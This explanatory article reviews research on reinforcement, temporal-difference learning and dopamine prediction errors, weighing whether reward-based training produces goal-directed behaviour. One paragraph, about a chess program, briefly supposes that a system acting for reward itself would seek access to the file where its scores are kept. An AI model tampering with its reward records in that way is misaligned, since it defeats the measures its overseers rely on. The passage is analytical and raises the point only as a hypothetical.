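# Does reinforcement create goal-directed minds? What research on dopamine and temporal-difference learning shows

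## What do reinforcement, temporal-difference learning and goal-directed action mean?

Reinforcement is the strengthening of behaviour by what follows it. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses the lever more often. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for more than a century. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, works similarly. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The two fields have grown close, partly because many neuroscientists think brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons carry an error signal that some of these programs also compute.

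Given that closeness, one might reason that because animals learn from a reward signal and have goals, artificial neural networks trained by reward will have goals too. These networks are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A stronger version of the argument adds that their goal will be reward itself.

Each step needs evidence. Suppose a dog runs to the kitchen whenever the fridge door opens, and its owner has often dropped cheese there. The cheese may have taught the dog to run, but some dogs follow their owners everywhere, so the owner would have to stop dropping cheese and see whether the running fades. Even if it does, the dog might not be running *for* the cheese, because the sound of the door may trigger the running by itself. Nobody could ordinarily tell the difference, but it would show the day after cheese had made the dog ill. If the dog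 runs for cheese, it would stay in its basket. If it runs at the sound, it would still come to the kitchen but refuse to eat. And even a dog that runs for cheese wants, as far as anyone can tell, the cheese, and need not want whatever happens in its brain when cheese strengthens the running.

Applying the dog example to a network requires further assumptions. The dog probably liked cheese before training, in which case training taught it where to find cheese but did not create the appetite. A network may start with no appetite, and it may not learn the way a dog does.

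### From the law of effect to prediction errors

The classic statement of reinforcement is the law of effect, from Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to a situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defines a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behavior, as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid" and which it often acts to attain and preserve.

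In this theory, learning depends on how soon the reward follows the act. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which a cat must turn a button to get out, with the door opening one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds later. Learning would be fastest in the one-second box, and the cat would almost certainly never learn to escape promptly from the five-hundred-second box.

Thorndike denied that the idea of an act's result can itself produce the act, in human beings as well as cats, though many people at the time believed it could. He held that the law of effect, together with a law about sheer repetition, accounts for all learning. On this view, confinement is a stimulus, turning the button is a response, and the relief of escape only strengthens the link between them, so the cat does not turn the button in order to get out. The law of effect, as Thorndike understood it, is therefore a theory of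 reinforcement without goals, and anyone who argues from reinforcement to goals has to add something he thought unnecessary.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a dispute over how a rat finds its way through a maze. Stimulus–response theorists compared the rat's brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account left something out. He held that the rat builds something more like a map of its surroundings, called a cognitive map, and uses it to find its way.

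The best-known evidence for the map is latent learning. In the earliest experiment, one group of rats explored a maze without food and seemed to learn little. When the experimenters put food in the goal box, these rats rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout while there was no food to strengthen any particular turn. Dolan and Dayan also describe a later experiment with a similar result, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever, and the rats that had earned salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water. They had evidently learned that the lever brought salt, even though only thirst was driving them at the time.

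It is hard to test for goals in mazes because, as Dolan and Dayan point out, rats may have special machinery for spatial layout, or may simply approach places they associate with food, whether or not approaching brings the food. This is one reason later researchers preferred levers. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, also questions the usual account of Tolman's 1948 article as a break with behaviourism that announced a new cognitive psychology, arguing that it reads later ideas back into the article. If Delmore is right, Tolman's work is less closely connected to later ideas about inner maps than textbooks suggest, but his experimental results are unaffected.

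Meanwhile other psychologists were asking when an animal learns that one event predicts another. Leon Kamin found in the 1960s that pairing two events is not enough. If a tone already signals a shock, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the animal learns little about the light. The tone has blocked it. Kamin's explanation was that animals learn only when something surprises them, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a rule. Braun (2021), in *Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule 2020*, writes the surprise as

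δ = r − v

where r is the reward that arrives, v is the reward that the animal expected from all the signals present, added together, and δ (delta) is the prediction error. Each signal that was present then changes its strength in proportion to δ.

The course notes *The Rescorla-Wagner Model* set the reward at 1 and the learning rate at 0.09 (the product of two settings of 0.3). The expected reward from a new tone starts at 0. The first pairing produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.09; the second produces an error of 0.91 and raises it to about 0.17. The increases get smaller as the error shrinks, and the expectation passes 0.5 on the eighth pairing. If the experimenter adds a light once the expectation from the tone has reached 1, the combined expectation already equals the reward, so the error is zero and the expectation from the light stays at 0, an effect called blocking.

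However, the rule treats each trial as a single unit and ignores the order of events within it. It therefore cannot explain how an animal learns to respond to a bell that signals a light, which in turn signals food.

### The temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference (TD) learning fills that gap by using later predictions to correct earlier ones. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced the method with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives rain a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. A conventional learner waits until Saturday to compare every forecast with the weather that day, but a TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast.

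Sutton used a board game to show why learning from a guess can be better than waiting for the final result. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins by luck. A learner that uses only final results would rate the new position as a winning one, while a TD learner would rate it as bad. The TD learner's estimate is better because the new position led straight to one that usually loses.

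Reinforcement learning theory uses a few terms that Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) define formally in *Predictive representations*. A state is the learner's situation, such as a rat's place in a maze. An action is something the learner can do in that state. Each action leads to a next state and a reward, which is a number and may be zero. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action.

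The value of a state, written V(s), is the total reward that the learner can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Later reward usually counts for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay:

V(s) = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35.

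The learner does not know the true values and has to estimate them. After each step it computes the TD error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and uses the error to correct its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s) is what the learner expected before the step, and r + γV(s′) is what it has reason to expect afterward, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference δ is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The arrow means "becomes", and the learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one error moves the estimate. If the episode ends at s′, no more reward can follow, so V(s′) is zero and the TD error reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner error.

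Suppose a bell comes before a light and the light before food worth 1, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. On the first run, the bell's value stays at 0 because the light's value is still 0. The food then produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second run, the step from bell to light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before any food arrives, and the bell's value rises to 0.225. Over many runs, value spreads back from the food to the bell, until the light settles at 1 and the bell at 0.9. The food is then fully expected and produces no error, while a bell that rings unexpectedly produces a large one.

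The learner described so far only makes predictions. Sutton recommended TD methods for predicting "arbitrary events, not just goal-related ones", and a TD learner can forecast rain without having a goal that involves rain. The learner can also use the same error to learn which actions to take. In one common method, it keeps a value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. In another, a positive error strengthens whatever action the learner has just taken. This second method is nearly the law of effect, with an improvement in prospects in place of satisfaction, and it helps with the problem of Thorndike's slow box. If turning the button made a click that had come to predict release, the click could strengthen the turning at once.

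Engineers often call reward the agent's goal, meaning that the task they have set is to collect as much reward as possible. Even a table of numbers can do well at such a task, and whether the table has a goal in any further sense is a separate question.

### With and without a model

A model-free learner stores values or tendencies to act, built up from experience, and does not predict what each action leads to. A model-based learner stores what leads to what, and uses this to work out the consequences of possible actions when choosing.

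Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a three-armed maze. The left arm holds cheese worth 4 to a rat, the middle arm holds grain worth 3, and the right arm holds nothing. A model-free rat learns a value for each action: 4 for turning left, 3 for going straight on, and 0 for turning right. It turns left because that action has the highest value, but the values don't record that the reward is cheese. A model-based rat also turns left, but it does so because it knows that left leads to cheese and how much it currently likes cheese.

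Now the experimenter lifts each rat over the wall into the far end of the left arm, where it finds that the cheese is gone. Back at the junction, the model-based rat knows that turning left leads to that empty spot, so it heads for the grain. The model-free rat still stores a value of 4 for turning left, because it has not turned left since the change. It goes left and finds nothing, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value drops to 3.6. Two more wasted trips lower it to 3.24 and then to about 2.92, which is finally low enough for the rat to prefer the grain.

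The model-free rat adapts slowly but chooses quickly, because it only has to look up a number. Working out consequences, by contrast, soon becomes unmanageable, since three choices at each of ten junctions make 59,049 routes. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory. They also treat the two methods as ends of a spectrum, so a real animal may well use both.

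### What makes an action goal-directed

Dolan and Dayan state the two conditions that animal psychologists set for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, that is, the animal must believe that the action brings about the outcome. The animal must also want that outcome when it chooses. A habit is a response that past reinforcement has strengthened, and the animal performs it whatever the outcome is now worth.

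An action has to meet both conditions to be goal-directed. The dog in the kitchen may want cheese but run only because the door made a noise, in which case its belief that running brings cheese plays no part. Or it may know that running brings cheese but not want any, so the knowledge gives it no reason to run. Neither condition refers to consciousness or language, and experimenters can test both by observing behavior. To test the desire, they make the outcome unwanted and see whether the animal keeps working for it. To test the belief, they supply the outcome whether or not the animal acts, and see whether it stops acting.

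Under these definitions, the inference from reward to goals involves three separate questions: whether the system learns from reward, whether it acts to bring about outcomes, and whether the outcome it seeks is reward itself.

Showing that an animal learns from reinforcement does not show that it acts toward a goal. In Thorndike's account, his cat learned from reward but did not act in pursuit of any goal. Rats that explored an empty maze learned something useful for reaching food before there was any food to reinforce them, so knowledge that can serve a goal does not have to come from reinforcement.

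Whether a system acts for reward itself is the easiest of these questions to overlook, because reward and outcome usually occur together in training. Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for every win. Its engineers know that it learns from reward, because they wrote the rule that changes its weights. They would need experiments to determine whether it chooses moves because they lead to checkmate or only has a large stock of responses to patterns on the board. If it does look ahead and choose moves by their consequences, its goal might be checkmate or the reward of 1. Both goals would produce the same moves on the board. They would lead to different behavior if the program could also access the file where the scores are kept, because only a program that acts for reward would have a reason to do so.

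## Do dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence other neurons. Many of these cells lie in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, and send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. They usually fire slowly, with occasional bursts and dips. The bursts last one or two hundred milliseconds, according to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, published in 1997 by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, brought to prominence the idea that these brief changes, known as phasic dopamine, signal a TD error.

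The recordings came from monkeys that saw a light flash and then received a bit of apple or juice. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neurons at first did not respond to the light and fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they burst when the light came on instead, and their firing dipped if the juice then failed to arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons followed this pattern. A signal that only registered juice would not behave this way, because training changed the monkey's ability to predict the juice but not the juice itself.

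The TD equation gives the same pattern. Suppose juice is worth 1, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 1, so that a short delay costs nothing. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the learner expects nothing just before it, and the value of that moment stays at 0. Each trial produces two errors:

error at the cue = V(cue) − V(before the cue)

error at the juice = juice received − V(cue)

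After the trial, the value of the cue moves by half the error at the juice.

| Trial | V(cue) at the start | Error at the cue | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

On every trial with juice, the two errors add up to 1, and training moves more of that total from the juice to the cue. On the fourth trial, the prediction is 0.875 but no juice comes, so the error is −0.875, which corresponds to the dip. The cue's value then drops to about 0.44, so the next cue produces a smaller burst.

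Real neurons match the table only roughly. Luke Coddington, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that dopamine neurons usually still respond to a reward, though less strongly, even when the animal largely expects it. The shift from reward to cue does seem to be widespread. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured fast dopamine signals in the nasal lining of healthy people. Peak signals moved from the reward to the cue both when people learned to expect a drink and when they played an economic game for money. In the game, the pattern adjusted quickly after the experimenters changed the size or timing of the payment without warning. This is only indirect evidence about the neurons that Schultz recorded, because those are in the midbrain.

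### Blocking, and how to undo it

Recordings cannot show that the brain learns from the signal, because a burst that looks like an error might be a by-product of learning that happens elsewhere. To find out, experimenters have to change the burst and see whether learning changes too. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, another review, reports that the evidence was largely correlational until researchers could control dopamine neurons with light. In this technique, called optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein. They can then switch those neurons on or off at a precise moment by sending laser light through a thin optical fibre in the brain.

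In Kamin's blocking effect, an animal learns little about a cue added to one that already predicts food. On the error account, this is because the expected food produces no error. If a dopamine burst is the error, an artificial burst when the expected food arrives should make the animal learn about the added cue. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) describes a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that tested this. The animals did learn about the added cue, an effect known as unblocking.

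Silencing the neurons has the opposite effect. Starkweather and Uchida also describe an experiment in which animals learned that each of two cues brought three food pellets. When the cues came together, the animals should have expected six, and they got six, so there was nothing to learn. But the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons while the animals ate the last three pellets. Afterwards the animals responded less to one of the cues, as if those three pellets had never come. (The other cue kept its effect because the experimenters had continued to pair it, by itself, with three pellets.)

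The unblocking result might also have occurred because dopamine stimulation is itself rewarding, like an extra food pellet. An extra pellet would unblock learning too, because the animal would get more than it expected. Animals will work for the stimulation, and *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* describes an experiment in which they poked their noses into a hole for it without getting any food. The laser might raise the reward r in the equation, which would produce an error in the ordinary way, or it might raise the error δ directly.

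*Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues, 2022) separated these possibilities by testing whether rats would come to expect the stimulation. Rats first learned that a cue predicted sugar pellets, which came with dopamine stimulation from the start. The experimenters then added a second cue, keeping the same pellets and stimulation. If stimulation works like extra reward, the rats should already have expected it from the first cue and learned little about the second. Instead, they learned fully about the second cue, and in a later test they spent as much time at the food port during it as during an unblocked control cue. Rats that lacked the light-sensitive protein showed ordinary blocking, as did rats that received the stimulation between trials.

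The argument holds only if the laser forces a burst whatever the rat expects. If the laser only added a fixed amount to the neurons' normal response, the rat's expectation would keep rising until a natural dip cancelled the addition, and the error account would also predict blocking. Usypchuk and colleagues also allow that different dopamine neurons may carry different signals, and that stimulation may work as a reward when an animal has to act to get it. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) take a similar view of the main question in *Dopamine and learning*, published in *Current Biology*. They report that a new study confirms that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing how much the reward seems to be worth.

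These experiments concern the burst at the reward, but TD learning also requires the burst at the cue to be an error. Recordings do little to show whether it is. In the worked example, the error at the cue always equals the cue's value, because the value just before the cue is 0. So a burst at the cue might instead signal value, giving the rest of the brain an estimate of the coming reward.

Maes and colleagues tested this in 2020, again with blocking. As Starkweather and Uchida explain, animals first learned that one cue brought a reward. The experimenters then presented that cue for several seconds, followed by a new cue and the usual reward, and used a laser to silence the dopamine neurons at the start of the old cue. If the burst carries the value, silencing it should remove the expectation of reward, so the reward should surprise the animal and make it learn about the new cue. Instead,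 the new cue stayed blocked, which favours the error account, because silencing an error signal should leave the old cue's stored value unchanged. But the silencing was brief, so a value signal might have recovered before the new cue came on, and nobody recorded the neurons to check exactly how the laser affected them.

Some researchers think that phasic dopamine mainly affects what an animal does at the moment of release. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured the small forces that restrained mice exert during a conditioning task, and argue in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* that dopamine regulates performance instead of learning. It may well do both, as the title of *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* suggests. But an effect on performance alone doesn't explain the unblocked rats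 well, because they responded to the added cue in a test after the stimulation had ended.

### Learning by looking back

The most developed rival to the TD account comes from Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who falls ill soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person thinks back to what might have caused the illness and will avoid the restaurant in future, without having needed to continually predict illness during the meal.

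*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm called ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". After a meaningful event, such as a reward, the algorithm checks whether a cue preceded it more often than chance would predict. Suppose that, of 100 short stretches of time, 20 contain a bell and 10 contain food, and that the bell came just before the food in 8 of those 10. A bell then preceded food 80% of the time, against 20% expected by chance, so the bell is a good candidate for the cause. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, converts that 80% into a forecast that food will follow 40% of bells (0.8 × 10/20 = 0.4). In this theory, a dopamine burst marks an event as worth tracing back to its causes.

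TD learning and ANCCR make similar predictions about ordinary conditioning, and Jeong and colleagues' simulations of ANCCR reproduce blocking and unblocking. The researchers therefore designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. They report that the results did not match TD learning's predictions in any of the tests.

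In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a TD error should start high and then fall slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that sugar was good.

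Another test extended the delay between a cue and sugar water from 3 to 9 seconds. A more distant reward has a lower discounted value, so the burst at the cue should have shrunk. The mice learned to lick later, but the burst did not change significantly. In a third test, the sugar water stopped coming, and dopamine neurons kept responding to the cue well after the mice had stopped licking.

The most direct test used two cues followed by a reward, like the bell, light and food in the earlier example, where the value of the light teaches the learner about the bell. The experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Their TD model predicted that, with suppression this strong, the mice would not learn the task and the first cue would come to produce a strong dip in dopamine. Instead, every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to produce a burst.

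### What the animal takes its situation to be

How much these results weaken the TD account depends on which states the model assumes. A TD learner assigns values to states, but the TD equation does not specify which states an animal distinguishes. A researcher modeling a mouse has to decide, for example, whether the mouse can tell two seconds after a cue from three, or whether the wait between trials has its own value. Jeong and colleagues tested TD learning with conventional choices about states and acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other choice.

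Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that this weakens the challenge considerably. His group had run the same tests and found that TD models could explain most of the data, but had not yet published the work. Namboodiri sees the flexibility as a weakness of the TD account. If TD learning succeeds whenever some version of it fits the data, no experiment can refute it. Both have a point, and a better test would be one for which TD models with very different states all make the same prediction.

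Naoshige Uchida, a neuroscientist at Harvard, describes such an experiment in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*. Uchida's group had mice move through a virtual-reality scene towards a reward and sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. A sudden jump towards the reward raises the value of the mouse's position, so a TD error should briefly rise. It should briefly fall after a jump away. Dopamine rose and fell as predicted. Jeong and colleagues say ANCCR can reproduce this result, but Uchida's group examined the output of their code and disagrees. Uchida adds that dopamine dips more when a 90% likely reward is left out than when a 10% likely one is, and that ANCCR can match this only with extra assumptions.

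*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the theories with an experiment on contingency, the extent to which a cue changes the chance of a reward. Mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. Some of the mice then began to receive extra water between these trials without warning, while others received the same extra water after a new odour, C. In both groups, odour A was as reliable as before, but the extra water reduced its contingency, as psychologists usually calculate it, from 0.75 to 0.25.

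The groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice that received unannounced water licked less in anticipation after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In mice that received announced water, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell less. A simple contingency theory therefore cannot explain the results. A theory in which animals learn which cues preceded a reward does not obviously explain them either, because odour A came before half of the rewards in both groups.

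TD learning can explain the difference if the wait between trials has a value. The error at the cue is V(cue) − V(before the cue), and the worked example set the second term to 0. When water can arrive at any moment, the wait has a positive value, which reduces the error. If odour A has a value of 0.75 and the moment before it has a value of 0.3, the error at odour A is 0.45 rather than 0.75. When an odour always precedes the water, the wait has less value, because no water can come until some seconds after the next odour.

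Qian and colleagues also had to explain how a mouse would value a wait of uncertain length. In their model the mouse is in one of two states, an early part of the wait or a late part in which the next trial could begin at any time. It cannot observe which, so it assigns a probability to each. These probabilities are the belief state, and the value of the moment is their weighted average:

V = P(early) × V(early) + P(late) × V(late)

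Suppose the early state is worth 0.2 and the late state 0.6. A mouse that thinks there is a 25% chance it is in the late state estimates the current value at 0.3. Some seconds later, when it puts that chance at 75%, its estimate is 0.5. The mice's licking was consistent with this. In the group that received unannounced water, an odour that signalled no reward made the mice stop licking, and they slowly started again as the next trial approached.

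A critic could still object that the researchers chose a set of states to fit their data. They tried several, and some failed. A model with no states for the wait predicted no change in either group, while one with a perfect clock predicted a fall in both. Two other results weaken the objection. Belief states already had support from an older experiment, which Starkweather and Uchida describe, in which reward came at a variable time after a cue. When reward came on only 90% of trials, the longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was to get none, and the latest rewards produced the largest dopamine responses. This did not happen when reward was certain. Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone, with the TD error as their only feedback. The networks developed internal states much like the ones the researchers had built by hand.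 A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the work reaffirmed the TD account against its recent challengers.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a reply from the ANCCR side, argues that mice may have treated odours A and C as roughly the same cue because both came before water. If so, a mouse looking back from announced water would always have found one of these cues, which would have protected the association between odour A and water. Unannounced water would have weakened that association. This explanation is plausible, especially since the networks that Qian and colleagues trained responded almost identically to the two odours. An experiment with odours that mice clearly distinguish would help test it.

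Another result in favour of looking back concerns the speed of learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one, so a mouse learns about as much in an hour from a few rewards as from many. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would learn more from many. The experiment by Qian and colleagues shows that TD learning can explain what happens when extra rewards weaken a cue. It does not address the speed of learning, the growing response to sugar water or the chain of two cues, and these results against TD learning still need an explanation.

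### A circuit that computes the difference

Another approach is to look for the neural mechanism that would compute a TD error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's laboratory, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) report that dopamine neurons and D1 neurons come close to computing this error. D1 neurons are cells in the striatum that have the D1 type of dopamine receptor.

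The researchers first used stimulation in place of a reward. Mice smelled an odour, and then a laser activated dopamine fibres in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. D1 neurons also became more active during the odour but did not respond to the dopamine release itself, which is how a signal of expected reward should behave.

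In mice without any of this training, the researchers then activated D1 neurons in various patterns and recorded the dopamine response. Dopamine rose in a burst when the activity suddenly started and dipped when it suddenly stopped. During steady activity, it settled slightly below its usual level. The TD equation predicts this shortfall, whereas a circuit that only detected change would have returned to its usual level. If value stays at V and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. For example, with V at 1 and γ at 0.9, the error is −0.1. The researchers estimated γ from the recordings at about 0.53 per second, which means that a reward one second away counts for about half as much as one now.

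The subtraction works because D1 neurons quickly excite dopamine neurons and then, after a delay, inhibit them. The dopamine neurons therefore respond to the present input minus the input of a moment ago. The excitation is surprising because D1 neurons are inhibitory, but they may cause it by suppressing other inhibitory cells.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial stimulation, and the learned responses to the odour and to missing stimulation were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. But an experiment with real water supports the same conclusion. When the researchers used a drug to suppress activity in the part of the nucleus accumbens that contains the D1 neurons, dopamine neurons' responses to expected water increased greatly, but their responses to unexpected water did not, as should happen if the drug had removed part of the expectation.

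*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports outside researchers' views of the study. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, praises it and says it supports the prediction-error model, but notes that nobody yet knows how the brain determines what a reward is worth. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham points out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions might have contributed, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to mice in natural settings. Namboodiri accepts that the study identifies a circuit for the subtraction but says it does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves comparing the present state with the previous one.

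That reply seems fair. The experiment shows what dopamine neurons do with input from D1 neurons, and a circuit that takes differences could fit more than one theory of learning. The result still makes the TD account more credible, because the circuit performs the subtraction that the theory requires, with the small shortfall that discounting predicts. On present evidence, many dopamine neurons carry something close to a TD error, at least in conditioning tasks, but it is unsettled whether TD learning fully explains what they do there. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

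Costa also wants to know whether stimulating the D1 neurons changes what mice choose, since Campbell and colleagues measured only facial movements. In most of the experiments described here, the animals did not have to choose anything, because the juice or water came whatever they did. A learner that only makes predictions could have produced every error in the table. If it has the right states, its TD errors show how its values change, but it need not be trying to get the juice.

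Dopamine can also affect choices. Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment in which mice chose between two levers, and silencing dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome made the mice less likely to choose the same lever again. Perhaps the mice expected less from that lever and chose the other one because they expected a better outcome. Or perhaps the missing dopamine only weakened a tendency to press, as in Thorndike's law of effect, and the mice had no outcome in mind. The mice would switch levers in either case, so even a perfect recording of the TD error would not show which explanation is right.

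## Does dopamine teach only how good things are?

A TD error is a single number. It can raise or lower the value of pressing a lever, but it doesn't specify whether the lever brings sugar or water. An animal that learned only from this number would resemble the model-free rat in the maze, which kept no record of the cheese. On the simple theory, the brain learns about particular outcomes through a separate process that doesn't involve dopamine. If dopamine also helps animals learn what leads to what, then a signal that many neuroscientists have treated as serving only reward learning also helps build the knowledge that goal-directed action needs.

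Sensory preconditioning is one way to test this, because its first stage involves no reward. A rat hears clicks followed by a tone, several times, and gets no food. Later the tone comes with sugar pellets. When the experimenter then plays the clicks alone, the rat goes to the food cup, although food has never followed the clicks. During the first stage, the rat must have learned that the clicks lead to the tone. Neither sound had any value then, so there was no error in predicted reward to learn from.

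### A burst between two neutral cues

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, used a design their laboratory had introduced in 2017, which combines preconditioning with blocking. The cues varied from rat to rat, but a typical rat was first shown a flashing light followed by a tone, 16 times. The next day, clicks sometimes accompanied the light, and the tone followed as usual. Because the light already predicted the tone, the rat should have learned little about the clicks.

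On these trials, a laser activated the rat's dopamine neurons for a second or two as the tone began. On other trials, the light came with a siren, and the laser came on two to three minutes after the tone ended, to test whether stimulation at any time would improve learning. The cues in a third pair, a steady light and a noise, were both new to the rat, so nothing blocked learning about them. A control group went through the same procedure, including the laser, but their neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein.

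Over the next four days the tone came with sugar pellets, without the laser. Finally the experimenters played each of the other sounds alone, without food, and measured how much the rats went to the food cup. The 2017 experiment, with 18 stimulated rats and 19 controls, came out like this:

| Cues before the tone | Laser | Later response to the sound: stimulated rats | Later response to the sound: control rats |
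|---|---|---|---|
| Steady light and noise | None | High | High |
| Flashing light and siren | Minutes after the tone | Low | Low |
| Flashing light and clicks | At the start of the tone | High | Low |

The burst seems to have restored the blocked learning. But it might instead have made the clicks attractive in themselves, and this could have drawn the rats to the food cup. To test this, the experimenters took ten of the stimulated rats and put half of them off the sugar pellets. Five ate pellets just before an injection that caused nausea. The other five had the same injection but ate their pellets about six hours later, so they had no reason to connect the two. When the clicks played again, the rats that had gone off sugar made fewer visits to the food cup.

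Nothing had happened to the clicks in the meantime, so a value stored for them should not have changed. The rats could respond less only if the clicks, through the tone, made them expect sugar in particular. The burst also had not simply strengthened the habit of visiting the cup, because the rats hardly visited it during the stage when the laser was used.

The statistical evidence from 2017 is limited. If stimulation had no effect, chance would produce a gap between the groups as large as the one observed about 5% of the time, and the devaluation test had only five rats per group. Sharpe and colleagues found the unblocking again in 2020, with eight rats per group, which strengthens the evidence. The 2017 work also included the opposite manipulation, using a laser to silence dopamine neurons at the moment one neutral sound gave way to another. Rats later responded less to the first sound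 than to a control sound, which suggests that this kind of learning normally depends on dopamine.

The 2020 experiments tested whether the burst had also given the clicks any value. Rats will usually press a lever to hear a sound that has acquired value, even after the food it predicts has become unwanted. These rats pressed for the tone that had been paired with sugar, but they pressed no more for the clicks than for the siren. They also pressed to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, so the laser was working.

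A second experiment tested the two explanations against each other. In ordinary preconditioning, a dozen or so pairings of two cues produce the effect, but 48 pairings weaken it. The usual explanation is that the animal comes to treat the second cue, when it follows the first, as a different event from the second cue alone. Adding bursts to 12 pairings should therefore make rats visit the food cup more if bursts add value, but less if they speed up learning about the cues, since the rats would then behave as if overtrained. The rats visited less, which is consistent with faster learning about the cues.

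Dopamine may still teach value in some cases. Finding no difference in lever pressing among so few rats is weak evidence that there was none. Sharpe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly paired a cue with dopamine stimulation and nothing else, and the animals came to work for the cue. What a burst teaches may depend on what else is happening.

### Surprise about which reward arrives

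If dopamine helps animals learn about particular outcomes, it should respond when an outcome is different but no better or worse. Takahashi and colleagues tested this in 2017 by switching the flavour of a reward that rats expected, while keeping the amount the same. Dopamine neurons fired more after the switch, even though the reward prediction error should have been zero if the rats liked both flavours equally. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that researchers have found these identity errors in people too. It explains that an animal would need them because it can work out what a coming reward is worth to it now only if it knows the reward's features. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* adds that dopamine affects whether animals learn about a reward's features.

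Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the combined response of dopamine neurons to a switch of flavour reflects which reward was the surprise, not only that something unexpected happened. They used a decoding analysis, which tests how much an observer could work out from the combined activity of many neurons.

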